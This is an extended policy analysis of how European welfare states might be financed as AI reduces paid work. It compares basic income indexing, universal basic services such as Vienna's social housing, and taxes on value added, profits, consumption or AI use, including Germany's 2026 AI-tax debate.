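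A lasting loss of paid work is the strongest reason to drop the duty to seek work, but it does not by itself justify paying everyone. If 30% of German workers never earned a living wage again, paying €1,200 a month to those 13.8 million people would cost about €200 billion a year, or 4.4% of today's GDP. Paying everyone that amount would cost 27%. A negative income tax could give these workers the same income as a basic income would, and would let them keep a reasonable part of any earnings from occasional work.

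The savings from a means test shrink as more people need the money. If 80% of residents had no other income, a targeted payment would cost about four fifths as much as a universal one, and officials would have to check everyone to exclude the other 20%. A basic income would then be simpler and less intrusive, though it would still need supplements for people with disabilities or high rents.

### How the payment should grow

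Whether a government ties a basic income to prices or to output makes no difference in the first year, but over ten years it can change both the payment and the tax that funds it. The table uses the earlier example, in which the economy grows by 20% while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, so total wages do not grow and capital income rises by half. Population stays the same.

| Basic income of €1,200 | At the start | After ten years, tied to prices | After ten years, tied to output |
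|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment in today's money | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,440 |
| Cost as % of output | 27 | 22.5 | 27 |
| Cost as % of all wages | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| Cost as % of all capital income | 67.5 | 45 | 54 |

If wages fund the payment, tying it to output raises the burden on workers from 45% to 54% of their pay, even though their pay has not grown. If capital funds it, the burden falls from 67.5% to 54% of capital income, and recipients still share fully in growth. But Germany couldn't fund €1,200 a month from capital alone at the start, because a 67.5% tax would be extremely hard to collect and would come on top of existing taxes on capital.

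A smaller payment is more realistic. A tenth of capital income in this example would provide every resident with about €180 a month, which is the dividend shown in the household table. Ten years later, the same share would provide about €270. Linking the payment to capital income, as Growiec and colleagues propose, has the advantage that the payment would grow faster than output, because capital income does. But it would also fall when profits fell, and a cut in a recession would be especially harmful to people with no other income.

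People without other income therefore need a guarantee that does not depend on this year's profits. Tying it only to the general price index would protect what it buys on average, but poor households' cost of living could rise faster than the index if AI made software and entertainment cheaper while rents rose.

The choice also depends on how long people rely on the payment. Someone who needs it for six months between jobs loses little if it follows prices. But if the economy grows by 3% a year for twenty years, a price-linked payment loses about 45% of its value relative to output. A person who could never earn a wage again would be living on today's minimum in a country 80% richer. Germany's present rule for minimum income weights prices at 70% and net wages at 30%, so it would not help that person much if wages stood still while profits grew. In that case, the guarantee should follow output,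 averaged over several years so that a recession does not cut it, with any dividend from profits paid on top.

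## Public services in place of cash

The German graduate spends €437 of his €1,000 minimum income on rent and heating. If his city provided a heated flat for free, he would need only €563 in cash and would not have to worry whether his benefit kept up with rents. The flat would be a service in kind, provided directly instead of as money to pay for it. European states already provide schooling and most health care this way. Universal basic services is a proposal to widen the range of services everyone gets free or at low cost.

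### The British proposal

Researchers at University College London developed the idea in *Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017), which lists seven services that everyone should have. Britain already provides three of them: health care, education, and legal and democratic services. The table shows what the other four would cost.

| Service | What it would include | Cost per year | Weekly value to the poorest tenth | Same money shared equally as cash |
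|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1.5 million new social homes, rent-free, with help for utility bills | £13.0bn | £39.48 | £3.85 |
| Food | A third of all meals for the 8% of households that struggle to afford food | £4.0bn | £24.88 | £1.19 |
| Transport | Free local buses | £5.2bn | £2.44 | £1.54 |
| Information | Basic phone, internet and television licence | £19.9bn | £5.43 | £5.88 |

The services would have cost about £42 billion in total, or 2.3% of Britain's GDP at the time. Portes and colleagues estimate that a basic income of £73 a week would have cost roughly six times as much. They proposed paying for the services by lowering the income at which people start to pay income tax from £11,500 to £4,300 a year.

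They also conclude that services always give the poorest more than the same money would as cash. Their figures for information services don't support this, and they appear to compare the value of services per household with cash per person. They put the total value to the poorest tenth at £83 a week, although the four rows of their table add up to £72. More importantly, almost 90% of the gain comes from shelter and food, which would go only to people in need, so targeted cash could do much the same. For example, £4 billion shared among the 2.2 million households that struggle to afford food would give each about £35 a week.

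### Are services cheaper and fairer?

A better argument for services starts from what people need. Gough (2020), in *The Case for Universal Basic Services*, points out that meeting one need does not make up for leaving another unmet. More schooling, for example, does not feed someone who is hungry. Needs also have a limit, unlike wants, so a state can aim to give everyone enough.

Gough then argues that markets often meet these needs badly. Bus and broadband networks are expensive to build, so one company tends to dominate an area and can overcharge. Patients know too little to judge whether they need an operation. Public provision can spread fixed costs across more people and save them the trouble of comparing providers.

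The evidence for this comes mostly from health care. Coote, Kasliwal and Percy (2019), in *Universal Basic Services*, cite figures showing that the United States spent £6,311 per person on health, compared with £2,777 in Britain, yet life expectancy was 78.8 years in the United States and 81.4 in Britain. Diet and violence also affect how long people live, so the health system can't explain the whole difference. The argument is much weaker for food, because supermarkets compete and shoppers can judge what they buy.

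Gough reports that in the late 2000s, public services in 27 OECD countries were worth 76% of disposable income for the poorest fifth of people and 14% for the richest fifth. But if the richest fifth had about five and a half times as much income as the poorest, both groups received services worth the same amount of money, and an equal cash payment would have reduced inequality just as much.

Services have an advantage over equal payments when people's needs differ. If a government closed its hospitals and gave everyone an equal share of the health budget, a healthy person would have money to spare and a cancer patient would have far too little. This is a strong reason to provide health care and long-term care as services. It applies less to phones and bus travel, because most people's basic needs for these cost about the same.

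### Choice, quality and the weekly shop

The usual objection to replacing cash with services is that cash lets people choose. Free buses do nothing for a villager who has no bus stop, as Gough accepts, and someone who would rather cycle can't exchange her free travel for a bicycle. Gough replies that a democracy can decide what people need, for example through citizens' assemblies advised by experts. That may settle what a decent service includes, but it won't satisfy someone who disagrees with the assembly. People lose the least choice when they would have bought the service anyway. If broadband becomes free, a household that already pays for it can spend the saving as it likes.

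Quality is a more practical problem. Coote and colleagues want local people to help design services, while the state funds those services and enforces standards. These aims can conflict, because services will differ more if towns have more freedom. Coote and Percy, in their 2020 book on the proposal, observe that when free schools and health care get worse, this encourages more people to pay for private ones. Those people may then be less willing to pay taxes for services they don't use. Coote and colleagues also concede that critics who doubt the state's competence to run these services, or voters' willingness to pay for them, raise "all valid points".

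Finally, services do not cover clothes or most food, as their supporters generally agree. Coote and Percy reject a basic income but want everyone to have a right to a minimum income. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The case for a Social Guarantee* combines services with fair wages and an income guarantee. Portes and colleagues also estimated that a cash supplement of £20 a week would cost £44.5 billion, more than all four new services together. Services can therefore reduce how much cash people need, but someone without a wage still needs a good deal.

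### Vienna's housing

Vienna started building municipal flats in 1919 and now owns around 220,000, about a quarter of the city's homes. Limited-profit housing associations own nearly as many. Together, the city and the associations house 55% of Vienna's renting households, according to *Sozialer Wohnbau und Wohnkostenentwicklung am Beispiel Wiens* (Baumgartinger and Jäger, 2026). Tenants pay rent, so the housing is low-cost rather than free.

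The associations build with public loans and grants, and in return the law limits their rents to what the building costs. They must put any surplus into new homes or renovation, so the money stays in the sector, according to Housing Europe (2026), a federation of social housing providers. Tenants moving into a new building may also have to pay up to €500 per square metre upfront, or €30,000 for a flat of 60 square metres. This keeps the monthly rent down but shuts out people without savings, although the city offers cheap loans.

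A "housing contribution" charged on wages also helps to pay for the system, and it adds to the cost of employing someone. Vienna recently raised this charge by 50%. In April a member of parliament objected that the extra €240 million would fill holes in the budget without producing a single flat (Austrian Parliament, 2026). The city is short of money, and Ritt (2026), of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, lists the contribution among the city's budget measures for the year. The Greens had already called a debate in January about the diversion of housing subsidies (Wiener Landtag, *Wörtliches Protokoll*, 2026).

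To apply for a flat through the city, a person must have lived in Vienna for two years and be an Austrian citizen or have equivalent status. A single person may earn up to €61,280 a year after tax, a limit so high that 75% of residents earn less, according to socialhousing.wien's *Flat Allocation Criteria*. Applicants get extra points if, for example, they live in an overcrowded flat, raise children alone or are moving into their first home. A graduate who grew up in Vienna could therefore qualify without ever having worked, but one who arrived last year could not. The city allocates its own flats and about a third of the associations' flats. People apply directly to the associations for the rest and may wait months or years.

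Baumgartinger and Jäger used surveys from 2010 to 2024 to compare what tenants pay. Private tenants had the highest housing costs, the steepest increases and the heaviest burden relative to income. Association tenants had the lightest burden and were the most satisfied. Renters in Vienna also spent a much smaller share of their income on housing than renters in Berlin and Hamburg, even though Vienna is more densely populated and was growing faster. They suggest that Vienna's large stock of social housing could explain this, but a comparison of three cities that also differ in their rent laws can't prove it.

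The city of Vienna claims in a brochure from its housing advice service, Wohnberatung Wien (2026), that subsidised building holds down prices across the market. This is plausible because people with a cheap flat don't compete for private ones. But it hasn't kept private rents low everywhere. In the central district, the surcharge that landlords of older, regulated flats may add for a good location rose from €4.17 per square metre in 1995 to €16.02 in 2023. New construction is now heading for a historic low and rents are rising, according to a report by two property companies described in Vindobona's *Problems on the Vienna Housing Market* (2026). People who already have a social flat are well protected, but the shortage mostly affects newcomers.

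Even municipal tenants have recently been spending a larger share of their income on housing, mainly because their real incomes have fallen. Cost-based rent protects tenants from increases made for profit, but it does not fall when they lose their jobs.

### A right that survives job loss

The clerk, the freelance translator and the graduate all have the same right to a service open to all residents, though their rights to unemployment insurance differ greatly. Automation does not change this, so of all the welfare state's commitments, services have the eligibility rules least exposed to AI.

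Public services also protect people from rising costs. If the state promises a hip operation and the operation becomes more expensive, the state pays the difference. A cash benefit tied to average prices would gradually buy less care if the price of care rose faster than the average.

Residence rules exclude other people, especially recent migrants. Coote and colleagues leave open whether eligibility should depend on citizenship or residence, and Vienna requires both a suitable legal status and two years in the city. Even a secure right to a service does not guarantee its funding. Taxes on wages pay for much of health care and schooling, and Vienna's housing contribution is also levied on wages. Existing flats are financially safer than most services because rents cover much of their running costs, whereas schools need new funding for teachers' pay every year.

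### Automating services or helping the staff

In the model that Bastani and colleagues use to study EU budgets, automating public services makes the deficit slightly worse if services grow as fast as people want. The table shows what happens when machines take over 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector, with changes in the deficit given in points of value added.

| Public-service tasks that machines also take over | Change from service spending | Change from lost tax base | Total change in deficit | Total if services stay frozen |
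|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.12 | +0.70 | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| 2.5 points | +0.09 | +0.79 | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 5 points | +0.05 | +0.87 | +0.92 | −1.78 |

Automation makes services cheaper, and moving from the first row to the last saves 0.07 points of spending. But wages in the model depend on the private sector, so automating hospitals and schools leaves total pay unchanged. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, so revenue falls another 0.17 points behind the economy.

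Automating public services improves the budget in only two EU countries, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where labour and capital face similar tax rates, and the gain there is no more than 0.005 points. If machines were initially 30% cheaper than workers instead of 20%, automation would improve the budget in seven countries.

The deficit grows because a richer population asks for more care and schooling. Automation still increases the amount of services the state can afford, so the larger deficit is not a good reason to keep hospitals inefficient. If machines took over 10 percentage points of private-sector tasks and the state automated its services half as fast, it could expand them by 16.6% without a larger deficit. If it kept pace with the private sector, it could expand them by 19.9%.

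The budget does better when AI helps public employees do more without taking over their tasks. If a doctor diagnoses faster and sees more patients, each consultation costs less, but income does not shift to capital. The deficit falls whether services follow demand or stay frozen. On Bastani and colleagues' figures for the EU, if public employees got 10% more done, a unit of service would cost about 7% less. If services followed demand, the deficit would fall by roughly 0.4 points, offsetting almost half of the increase in their benchmark scenario. The same improvement among private-sector workers would raise the deficit if services followed demand, because of the Baumol effect.

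### Room for 7.3% more

In the benchmark scenario, governments can expand services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, while people want 11.3% more. If the economy starts at 100, the government initially spends 18.3 on public services. After automation, output is worth about 113, but tax revenue has grown more slowly. To keep the deficit steady, the government has to reduce spending on services from 18.3% to about 17.6% of the economy, which is now 19.9. Each unit of service costs 1.5% more than before, so this money buys 7.3% more services.

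Under the same conditions, people would want services worth about 20.7. A hospital that used to perform 1,000 operations could perform 1,073, but its patients would want 1,113. The government could raise taxes or charge fees to provide the remaining 40, or leave people to buy them privately.

Universal basic services would come on top of this. The British package would cost 2.3% of GDP, while freezing all existing services in the EU benchmark would save only about 1.5% of value added. The figures come from different places and years, but they suggest growth from AI would not pay for four new services at today's tax rates, even if hospitals and schools got nothing extra.

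### AI in clinics, classrooms and offices

Public services may have less to gain from AI than private firms do. Bastani and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found less potential for AI to raise efficiency in welfare services than in the rest of the economy, though the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022.

Some of the best evidence of improvement also comes from Sweden. The MASAI trial, which reported results in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Part of this is automation, because software replaced many second readings. Whether it saves money depends on how hospitals use the time radiologists gain. Many European health services are short of radiologists,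 so they would probably use that time to shorten waiting lists.

The gains in schools and offices look smaller. In a 2024 trial in 68 English secondary schools, science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31% less time preparing lessons, which saved them about 25 minutes a week. British civil servants who tried an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day, but an evaluation at the business ministry found no evidence that this made the ministry more productive. These trials used much weaker AI than agencies can buy now, but they show that saving staff time is easier than turning it into more or better services.

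People who use a service may also gain time, which budgets don't record. In *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, Coyle (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy, and argues that governments have mostly used AI to save themselves money. In Germany, where a third or more of entitled households may not claim minimum income, an AI assistant that filled in the forms could help many of them claim it. Spending on benefits would then rise because the scheme would be reaching more of the people it was meant for, but a finance ministry might count the increase as a failure.

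In a Google study of American users that Coyle advised on, government services and civic duties took up nearly 20 times as large a share of conversations with AI as of people's time. Many people evidently don't mind asking a machine about a tax form, but they may still want an official to be accountable for decisions about their case, especially a decision to stop their benefit.

Care is different because the company of another person is often part of the service. Coote and colleagues give the example of staff who deliver meals to housebound people and stay for a chat, which costs more but may make the person feel less lonely. If a council used AI to plan faster rounds, it could deliver more meals per hour and report higher productivity, but staff would have less time to talk, and some people might lose their only conversation of the day.

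## Taxes that could replace contributions on wages

Governments need another source of money if contributions no longer cover pensions and health care, or if they want services to grow faster than automation alone can pay for. Some proposals would tax more kinds of income, so that revenue keeps pace with the economy regardless of who earns the income. Others would make automation more expensive, so that firms replace fewer people. The two aims conflict, because a tax that succeeds in discouraging automation collects little money from it.

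| What the state taxes | Example | Who hands over the money |
|---|---|---|
| All personal income | France's generalised social contribution, since 1991 | Workers, pensioners and savers |
| Consumption | Germany's value added tax (VAT) rise in 2007 | Shops, which charge customers more |
| All value added in firms | Italy's regional tax, since 1998 | Firms, on pay and profits together |
| Profits and capital income | Corporation tax, taxes on dividends | Companies and shareholders |
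| Robots or automated tasks | South Korea's cut in tax relief for automation equipment | Firms that automate |
| AI revenue or use | The German proposal of October 2026 | AI suppliers or their customers |

### The same money from a different base

Workers receive 51.9% of value added in the EU, according to Bastani and colleagues. A 20% charge on wages therefore raises 10.4% of value added, the same as a 10.4% charge on value added itself. The table shows what happens if workers' share falls by 5 percentage points, to 46.9%, while both rates stay the same.

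| Charge | Rate needed at the start | Revenue at the start, % of value added | Revenue after the fall | Change relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On wages | 20.0% | 10.4 | 9.4 | −9.6% |
| On all value added | 10.4% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |
| On capital income only | 21.6% | 10.4 | 11.5 | +10.4% |

To make up the loss, the government would have to raise the charge on wages to 22.1%. A value-added levy avoids this and narrows the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. Replacing a 20% charge on wages with a 10.4% levy on all value added lowers the rate on labour by 9.6 points and raises the rate on capital by 10.4, so the gap shrinks by 20 points. Each point cut from the wage charge this way narrows the gap by one point. The EU's average gap of 17.4 points would disappear if governments replaced a 17.4% charge on wages with a levy of about 9% on value added. A shift of income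 from workers to owners would then no longer reduce the state's revenue, as long as the profits stayed in the country.

### Who pays

Suppose a country has four residents. Each month, an office clerk earns €2,400, a retired bus driver receives a pension of €1,900, a shareholder receives €2,400 in dividends, and a graduate receives €1,000 of minimum income. The state needs to raise €480 a month. The shareholder saves half her income, and the others spend all of theirs. A tax on all income would exempt minimum income.

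| Monthly payment | 20% on wages | 7.2% on all income | 7.4% on consumption | 10% on value added | 20% on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | €480 | €172 | €177 | €240 | €0 |
| Bus driver | €0 | €136 | €140 | €0 | €0 |
| Shareholder | €0 | €172 | €89 | €240 | €480 |
| Graduate | €0 | €0 | €74 | €0 | €0 |

The value-added column assumes that the clerk's employer passes on the levy in proportion to pay and profits, but the person who pays a tax may not be the one who bears it. Most economists think that employers' contributions eventually lower wages, so the clerk would probably gain from a cut in them after a few years. The same reasoning weakens the case for taxing capital. If investors respond to a national tax by building their data centres elsewhere, workers have less equipment and earn less. Owners of land, or of a company with few competitors, find it harder to pass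 the tax on.

### All income: the French contribution

France began to move away from wage contributions in 1991 with the *contribution sociale généralisée* (CSG), a flat-rate tax on earnings, most pensions and capital income. The rate started at 1.1% and is now 9.2% on earnings. Since 2026 the rate on most dividends and interest has been 10.6%. The CSG raises roughly €150 billion a year for social security rather than the general budget.

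In 2018 the government raised the CSG by 1.7 points and abolished employees' contributions to health and unemployment insurance, which together took 3.15% of pay. An employee earning €2,500 a month gained about €37. A pensioner with the same income, who had not been paying those contributions, paid €42.50 more. The increase caused so much anger that the government restored the old rate for pensioners on modest incomes after the yellow-vest protests.

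About two thirds of the revenue from France's generalised social contribution (CSG) comes from earnings and only about a tenth from capital. The tax applies when a person receives income, so an owner who leaves profits inside a company pays no CSG on them until she takes them out. The CSG is a good way to share costs between workers and pensioners, but it would tax only part of the income that shifts from wages to profits.

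### Consumption

VAT is easier to collect from foreign suppliers, because it applies where the customer is. It also has a large base that doesn't depend directly on the labour share. In 2007 Germany raised VAT from 16% to 19% and used one of the three points to lower unemployment contributions. France passed a similar swap in early 2012, but a new government repealed it before it took effect.

Replacing contributions on wages with a higher VAT leaves pensioners and people on benefits worse off unless the state raises their payments, because they pay more tax and gain nothing from lower contributions. Benefits tied to prices rise automatically to cover most of the increase, but German pensions, which are tied to wages, do not. Richer people save a larger share of their income, so VAT revenue may grow more slowly than the economy if profits go to a small number of owners.

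In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if AI displaces most human labour. These taxes fall on owners when they spend their profits, without discouraging them from investing. Consumption taxes would no longer be enough in their more distant scenario, in which autonomous AI systems produce most output and use much of it to expand. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest: a high tax now leaves less growth to tax later, so the best rate depends on how patient people are. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the other options they consider, including taxes on computing power and on unusually high profits.

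### Value added in firms

A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, and it consists mainly of pay, profits, interest and depreciation. Alfred Dallinger, Austria's social affairs minister in the 1980s, wanted to base employers' contributions on value added instead of wages alone. Opponents called this a machine tax. Chancellor Christian Kern revived the idea in 2016, but his conservative coalition partner rejected it. German Social Democrats have also debated versions of it since the 1980s.

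In 1998 Italy introduced a tax on the value added by firms, the regional tax on productive activities (IRAP), which replaced employers' health contributions and several other taxes. The standard rate is 3.9%, and the tax still helps to fund regional health services. For years firms complained that they owed it even when they made a loss, because they couldn't deduct their wage bill. Since 2015 they have been able to deduct the cost of permanent employees, which has removed much of the wage bill from the tax base. A similar Danish levy lasted only from 1988 to 1991. The EU's highest court then ruled that the Danish levy was too similar to VAT, which EU law does not allow countries to duplicate, though it later accepted IRAP.

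Replacing the wage charge with a levy on value added favours labour-intensive firms. Suppose a care home spends €85 of every €100 of value added on wages, and a data centre spends €15. The care home would pay €17 under the 20% wage charge and the data centre €3, while each would pay €10.40 under the value-added levy.

But the data centre must also replace its chips every few years. If this costs €50 of its €100, its profit is €35, and the levy takes nearly 30% of that profit. Letting firms deduct depreciation would avoid this but shrink the base. If depreciation were a fifth of value added across the economy, the rate would have to rise to 13%, and the data centre would pay €6.50.

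Cornelißen proposes a stricter version for Germany, in which firms with high profits relative to their staff costs pay a higher rate. The exemption for small firms would depend on revenue or value added, so that a law firm could not escape the levy by automating its way from 60 employees to 20. Firms that retrain staff or move them to other posts would pay less. The graduated rate is the design's weak point, since a wind farm with high profits and hardly any staff would pay a lot without having displaced anyone.

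### Profits, and AI from abroad

Taxing profits is the most direct response to a falling labour share, and most countries already have the necessary laws and tax offices. Julia Jirmann, of a German tax-justice network, rejects an AI tax for this reason in a debate with the journalist Max Hauser. She would prefer international rules against profit shifting, a tax on excess profits and a tax on billionaires (Jirmann and Hauser 2026, in *Debatte*). Excess profits are a good target in theory, because a company that earns far more than it needs to stay in business has little reason to cut production when the state takes part of the surplus.

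Profits are also easy to move, and a levy on value added has a similar weakness. Suppose a German insurer has value added of €100, with €80 going to wages and €20 to profit. It replaces half its staff, who were paid €40, with a subscription to a foreign AI service that costs €32. The subscription is a purchase from another firm, so the value added that the levy taxes falls to €68.

| Revenue from the insurer | Before | After |
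|---|---|---|
| 20% on wages | €16.00 | €8.00 |
| 10.4% on value added | €10.40 | €7.10 |
| 21.6% on profits | €4.30 | €6.00 |

Germany does recover about €5.10 of the €32 through VAT, because insurers, unlike car manufacturers, cannot reclaim the VAT on what they buy. *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit in Deutschland* (2026), a paper by the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association close to the conservatives, raises concerns about these payments to foreign suppliers. It argues for more data centres and AI companies in Germany and raises the question of whether sources other than wages should help fund social insurance.

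A tax on AI use would apply wherever the supplier is based. *Position* proposes charging for each token, the small unit of text or data that an AI model processes, because suppliers already count tokens to bill their customers and tax officials could audit the records. But a fixed charge per token would tax a medical diagnosis and a joke of the same length equally. As token prices fall, a fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price, while a percentage tax raises less per token. Firms could also run freely available models on their own computers, where no supplier counts the tokens.

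### The economics of taxing automation

The tax system can lead a firm to automate even when the machine saves society nothing. Suppose a worker costs €100 for a task and a machine costs €80. At the EU's average rates, the state takes €37 of the €100 and €15.70 of the €80, which leaves €63 for the worker and €64.30 for the machine's owner. The employer saves €20 by automating, but without taxes the machine would be slightly more expensive than the worker. *Position* defines a robot tax as one that removes this kind of bias. Lower charges on wages would do the same, and officials would not have to decide what counts as a robot.

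Economists have usually advised against taxing machines themselves. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and redistribute the proceeds through taxes on people. A tax of €25 on the €80 machine would raise no money, because the firm would keep the worker instead of buying the machine.

A temporary tax on robots may be justified when governments can't redistribute income perfectly. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are, so it has to redistribute by taxing income, and heavy taxes on high earners encourage them to work less. A robot tax reduces the need for such taxes by raising routine workers'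 wages relative to everyone else's. In this model, the best policy taxes robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still in the labour force. The tax falls to zero once they retire, because younger people can choose other occupations. If AI kept making newly learned skills obsolete, the case for the tax could last longer.

Uwe Thuemmel's model in *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) includes low-paid manual workers whom robots do not replace, which puts routine workers in the middle of the wage distribution. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine workers and the highest earners but widens the gap between routine workers and the lowest earners, so subsidising robots may be better than taxing them. Using American data, he finds that a robot tax has a small benefit, and that this benefit becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

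AI reverses part of this reasoning, since it can do the work of many well-paid people. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) distinguishes cognitive workers, whom AI can replace, from manual workers, and concludes that taxing AI becomes optimal once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Before that point, AI narrows the wage gap between the two groups. Growiec and colleagues assume that income from owning AI is more unequally distributed than income from other capital. Under that assumption, an AI tax that funds equal payments to everyone can reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, at least in the short run.

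### The layoff trap

Another argument for taxing automation is that displaced workers spend less, and most of the lost sales hit other firms (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). In one of the paper's examples, seven identical firms compete and AI does a task for 30% of the wage. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products.

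If the wage is €100, a firm that automates a task saves €70. The displaced worker loses €70 of income and spends €35 less on the industry's products. The industry's seven firms share the market equally, so the firm that automated loses only €5 of sales. It will automate whenever adapting its operations costs less than €65, but the firms as a group benefit only if that cost is below €35. With the adaptation costs in the example, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. No firm wants to stop alone, because the others' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would give up the savings from automating further.

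A tax of €30 on each automated task, equal to the sales that the other six firms lose, would make each firm stop automating at 35%. A 40% tax on profits wouldn't change a firm's best choice, because the firm would still keep 60% of whatever it gains by automating. A basic income gives people more to spend but doesn't change how much a firm saves by replacing a worker. Retraining helps if it leads to better-paid jobs, because displaced workers then keep spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a charge on automation itself fully corrects the problem.

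The result depends on how much income workers lose and where they spend it. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend some there, the problem shrinks but does not disappear. Europe's unemployment benefits also reduce it. If benefits and new jobs replaced 60% of lost pay instead of 30%, sales would fall by €20 per task, and the right tax would be about €17. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. A German machine builder that sells mostly abroad loses few customers when it dismisses staff, and a national tax would not restrain its foreign competitors.

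Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure each policy only by its effect on this one problem. Their finding about profit taxes is encouraging for a government that mainly needs money, because it means the state can in principle collect part of the gains without slowing adoption. In practice, profit taxes can still discourage investment, especially when firms cannot deduct all their costs.

### From Strasbourg to Berlin

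In February 2017 the European Parliament rejected a robot tax. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Social Democrat, had drafted a report on legal rules for robots that raised the possibility of taxing them to support or retrain displaced workers. Members adopted the report by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but without the tax. The resolution was not binding, so the vote was only a political signal. South Korea came closer to a robot tax that year, when it decided to reduce tax relief for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that this policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

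The idea returned in Germany in September 2026, when the Social Democrats' parliamentary group called for a broader financial base for the welfare state. The group wanted everyone in work, and further sources of income and value added, to contribute more over time, but it named no tax, rate or base. The liberal FDP took the proposal to mean a new AI tax on companies and replied that the Social Democrats were misjudging the country's dramatic situation, according to *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026).

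On 13 October, Germany's digital minister, Wildberger, proposed taxing the "extremely high revenue" from AI to retrain people for skilled trades or care work. He backed away that day, and he told an employers' conference that Germany had enough taxes, as Cornelißen describes. By late November he was calling an AI tax a long-term option, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

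The debate continued after his retreat. Karin Prien, the family minister and a deputy leader of the CDU, supported new forms of taxation in *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung* (2026). According to Jirmann and Hauser, finance minister Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, wants the proposals examined, while Chancellor Merz and economy minister Katherina Reiche are opposed.

Critics object to the tax for different reasons. In Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026), Birgit Janik, head of tax at the e-commerce association bevh, calls it a tax on progress and productivity. The experts in Kipper's article argue that it would not address the cause of social insurance's problems. Cornelißen objects that almost all software will soon contain an AI model, so nobody could say which revenue comes from AI. The Wirtschaftsrat der CDU cites a survey in which 54.5%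 of German firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40.9% in 2025.

The amount a tax on AI revenue could raise is another reason to doubt it. German pension insurance collected €305.9 billion in contributions in 2024 at a rate of 18.6%, so each percentage point raised about €16 billion. A 10% tax on AI revenue could replace one point only if taxable sales reached roughly €165 billion a year. Companies also owe a revenue tax when they make a loss, including the European AI developers Germany hopes will grow.

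A charge on layoffs would avoid the need to define AI revenue, but it would miss firms that simply hire less, as Danish firms that adopted AI did, and start-ups that never employed many people. A broader tax on value added or profits is therefore a more promising way to fund a welfare state than a special tax on AI. Emerging Europe's *Europe's welfare systems* describes researchers' proposal to tax automation technologies too, but as one of several new sources of revenue alongside property, wealth and pollution.

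### Does a taxpayer earn a pension?

Contributions give people a sense that they have paid for their benefits, and sometimes a legal claim to them. French law treats contributions and taxes differently. The Constitutional Council classed the generalised social contribution (CSG) as a tax in 1990, so paying it does not by itself entitle anyone to a benefit. In 2014 the Council struck down a cut in contributions for low-paid employees, because those employees would have paid less than others in the same scheme for the same benefits.

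France mostly used revenue from the CSG for benefits where the link to contributions matters least. The tax first funded family benefits and later replaced most employee contributions to health insurance. Health cover came to depend on work or stable residence, so people without a contribution record gained a firmer right to treatment. Pensions still rely heavily on contributions.

Since 2018, most employees in France have paid no contribution of their own to unemployment insurance, though employers still pay. Pensioners who pay the CSG help to fund the insurance but can't claim it. The benefit still depends on how long a person worked and how much they earned, so an earnings-related right can survive without an employee contribution.

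The right to unemployment benefit in France may have become easier for politicians to change. Unions and employers used to negotiate the rules, but from 2018 the government set the financial limits for their talks. When they failed to agree in 2019, the government raised the minimum period of work needed to qualify from four months to six. Between 2023 and 2026 the state also withheld about €12 billion of the compensation it would otherwise have paid the insurance fund for contribution exemptions. However, contributions did not prevent cuts in Germany, which reduced the maximum duration of unemployment benefit for older workers from 32 months to 18 in 2006.

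Germany could follow the French order and start with health and long-term care. Contributions for these take about 21% of wages up to the ceilings and make up half of all social contributions. Apart from sick pay, the benefits they fund don't depend on past earnings. Replacing most of these contributions with a levy on value added could roughly close the country's 17.5-point tax gap without changing anyone's pension rights.

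Pensions and unemployment insurance need more care because the German constitutional court protects pension rights as property, partly on the ground that people paid for them. A government could keep recording each month of insured work and the wage earned, even if taxes on profits supplied part of the money. A clerk who had worked for twenty years would then still have a claim that reflects those years. A graduate without paid work would help fund these benefits through taxes on his purchases and any dividends, so he could fairly ask why the record should count only paid work.

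## Public and shared ownership of capital

A funded pension gives a stake in AI profits only to people who have earned wages. To include a graduate who never finds a job, a state could hold shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or dividends. Or it could give every resident an account of shares, which supporters call universal basic capital. Either way, people would still receive part of the country's income if more of it went to owners instead of workers.

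A state can get a share of a company's profits by taxing them or by owning shares. If a company earns €100 million in Germany, a 20% tax on profits brings in €20 million, but only while the company records those profits in Germany. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a state that owns 20% of the shares receives a fifth of the dividends wherever the company operates. It can also vote at shareholder meetings. However, the state has to buy the shares or take them from someone, while it can introduce a tax without buying anything.

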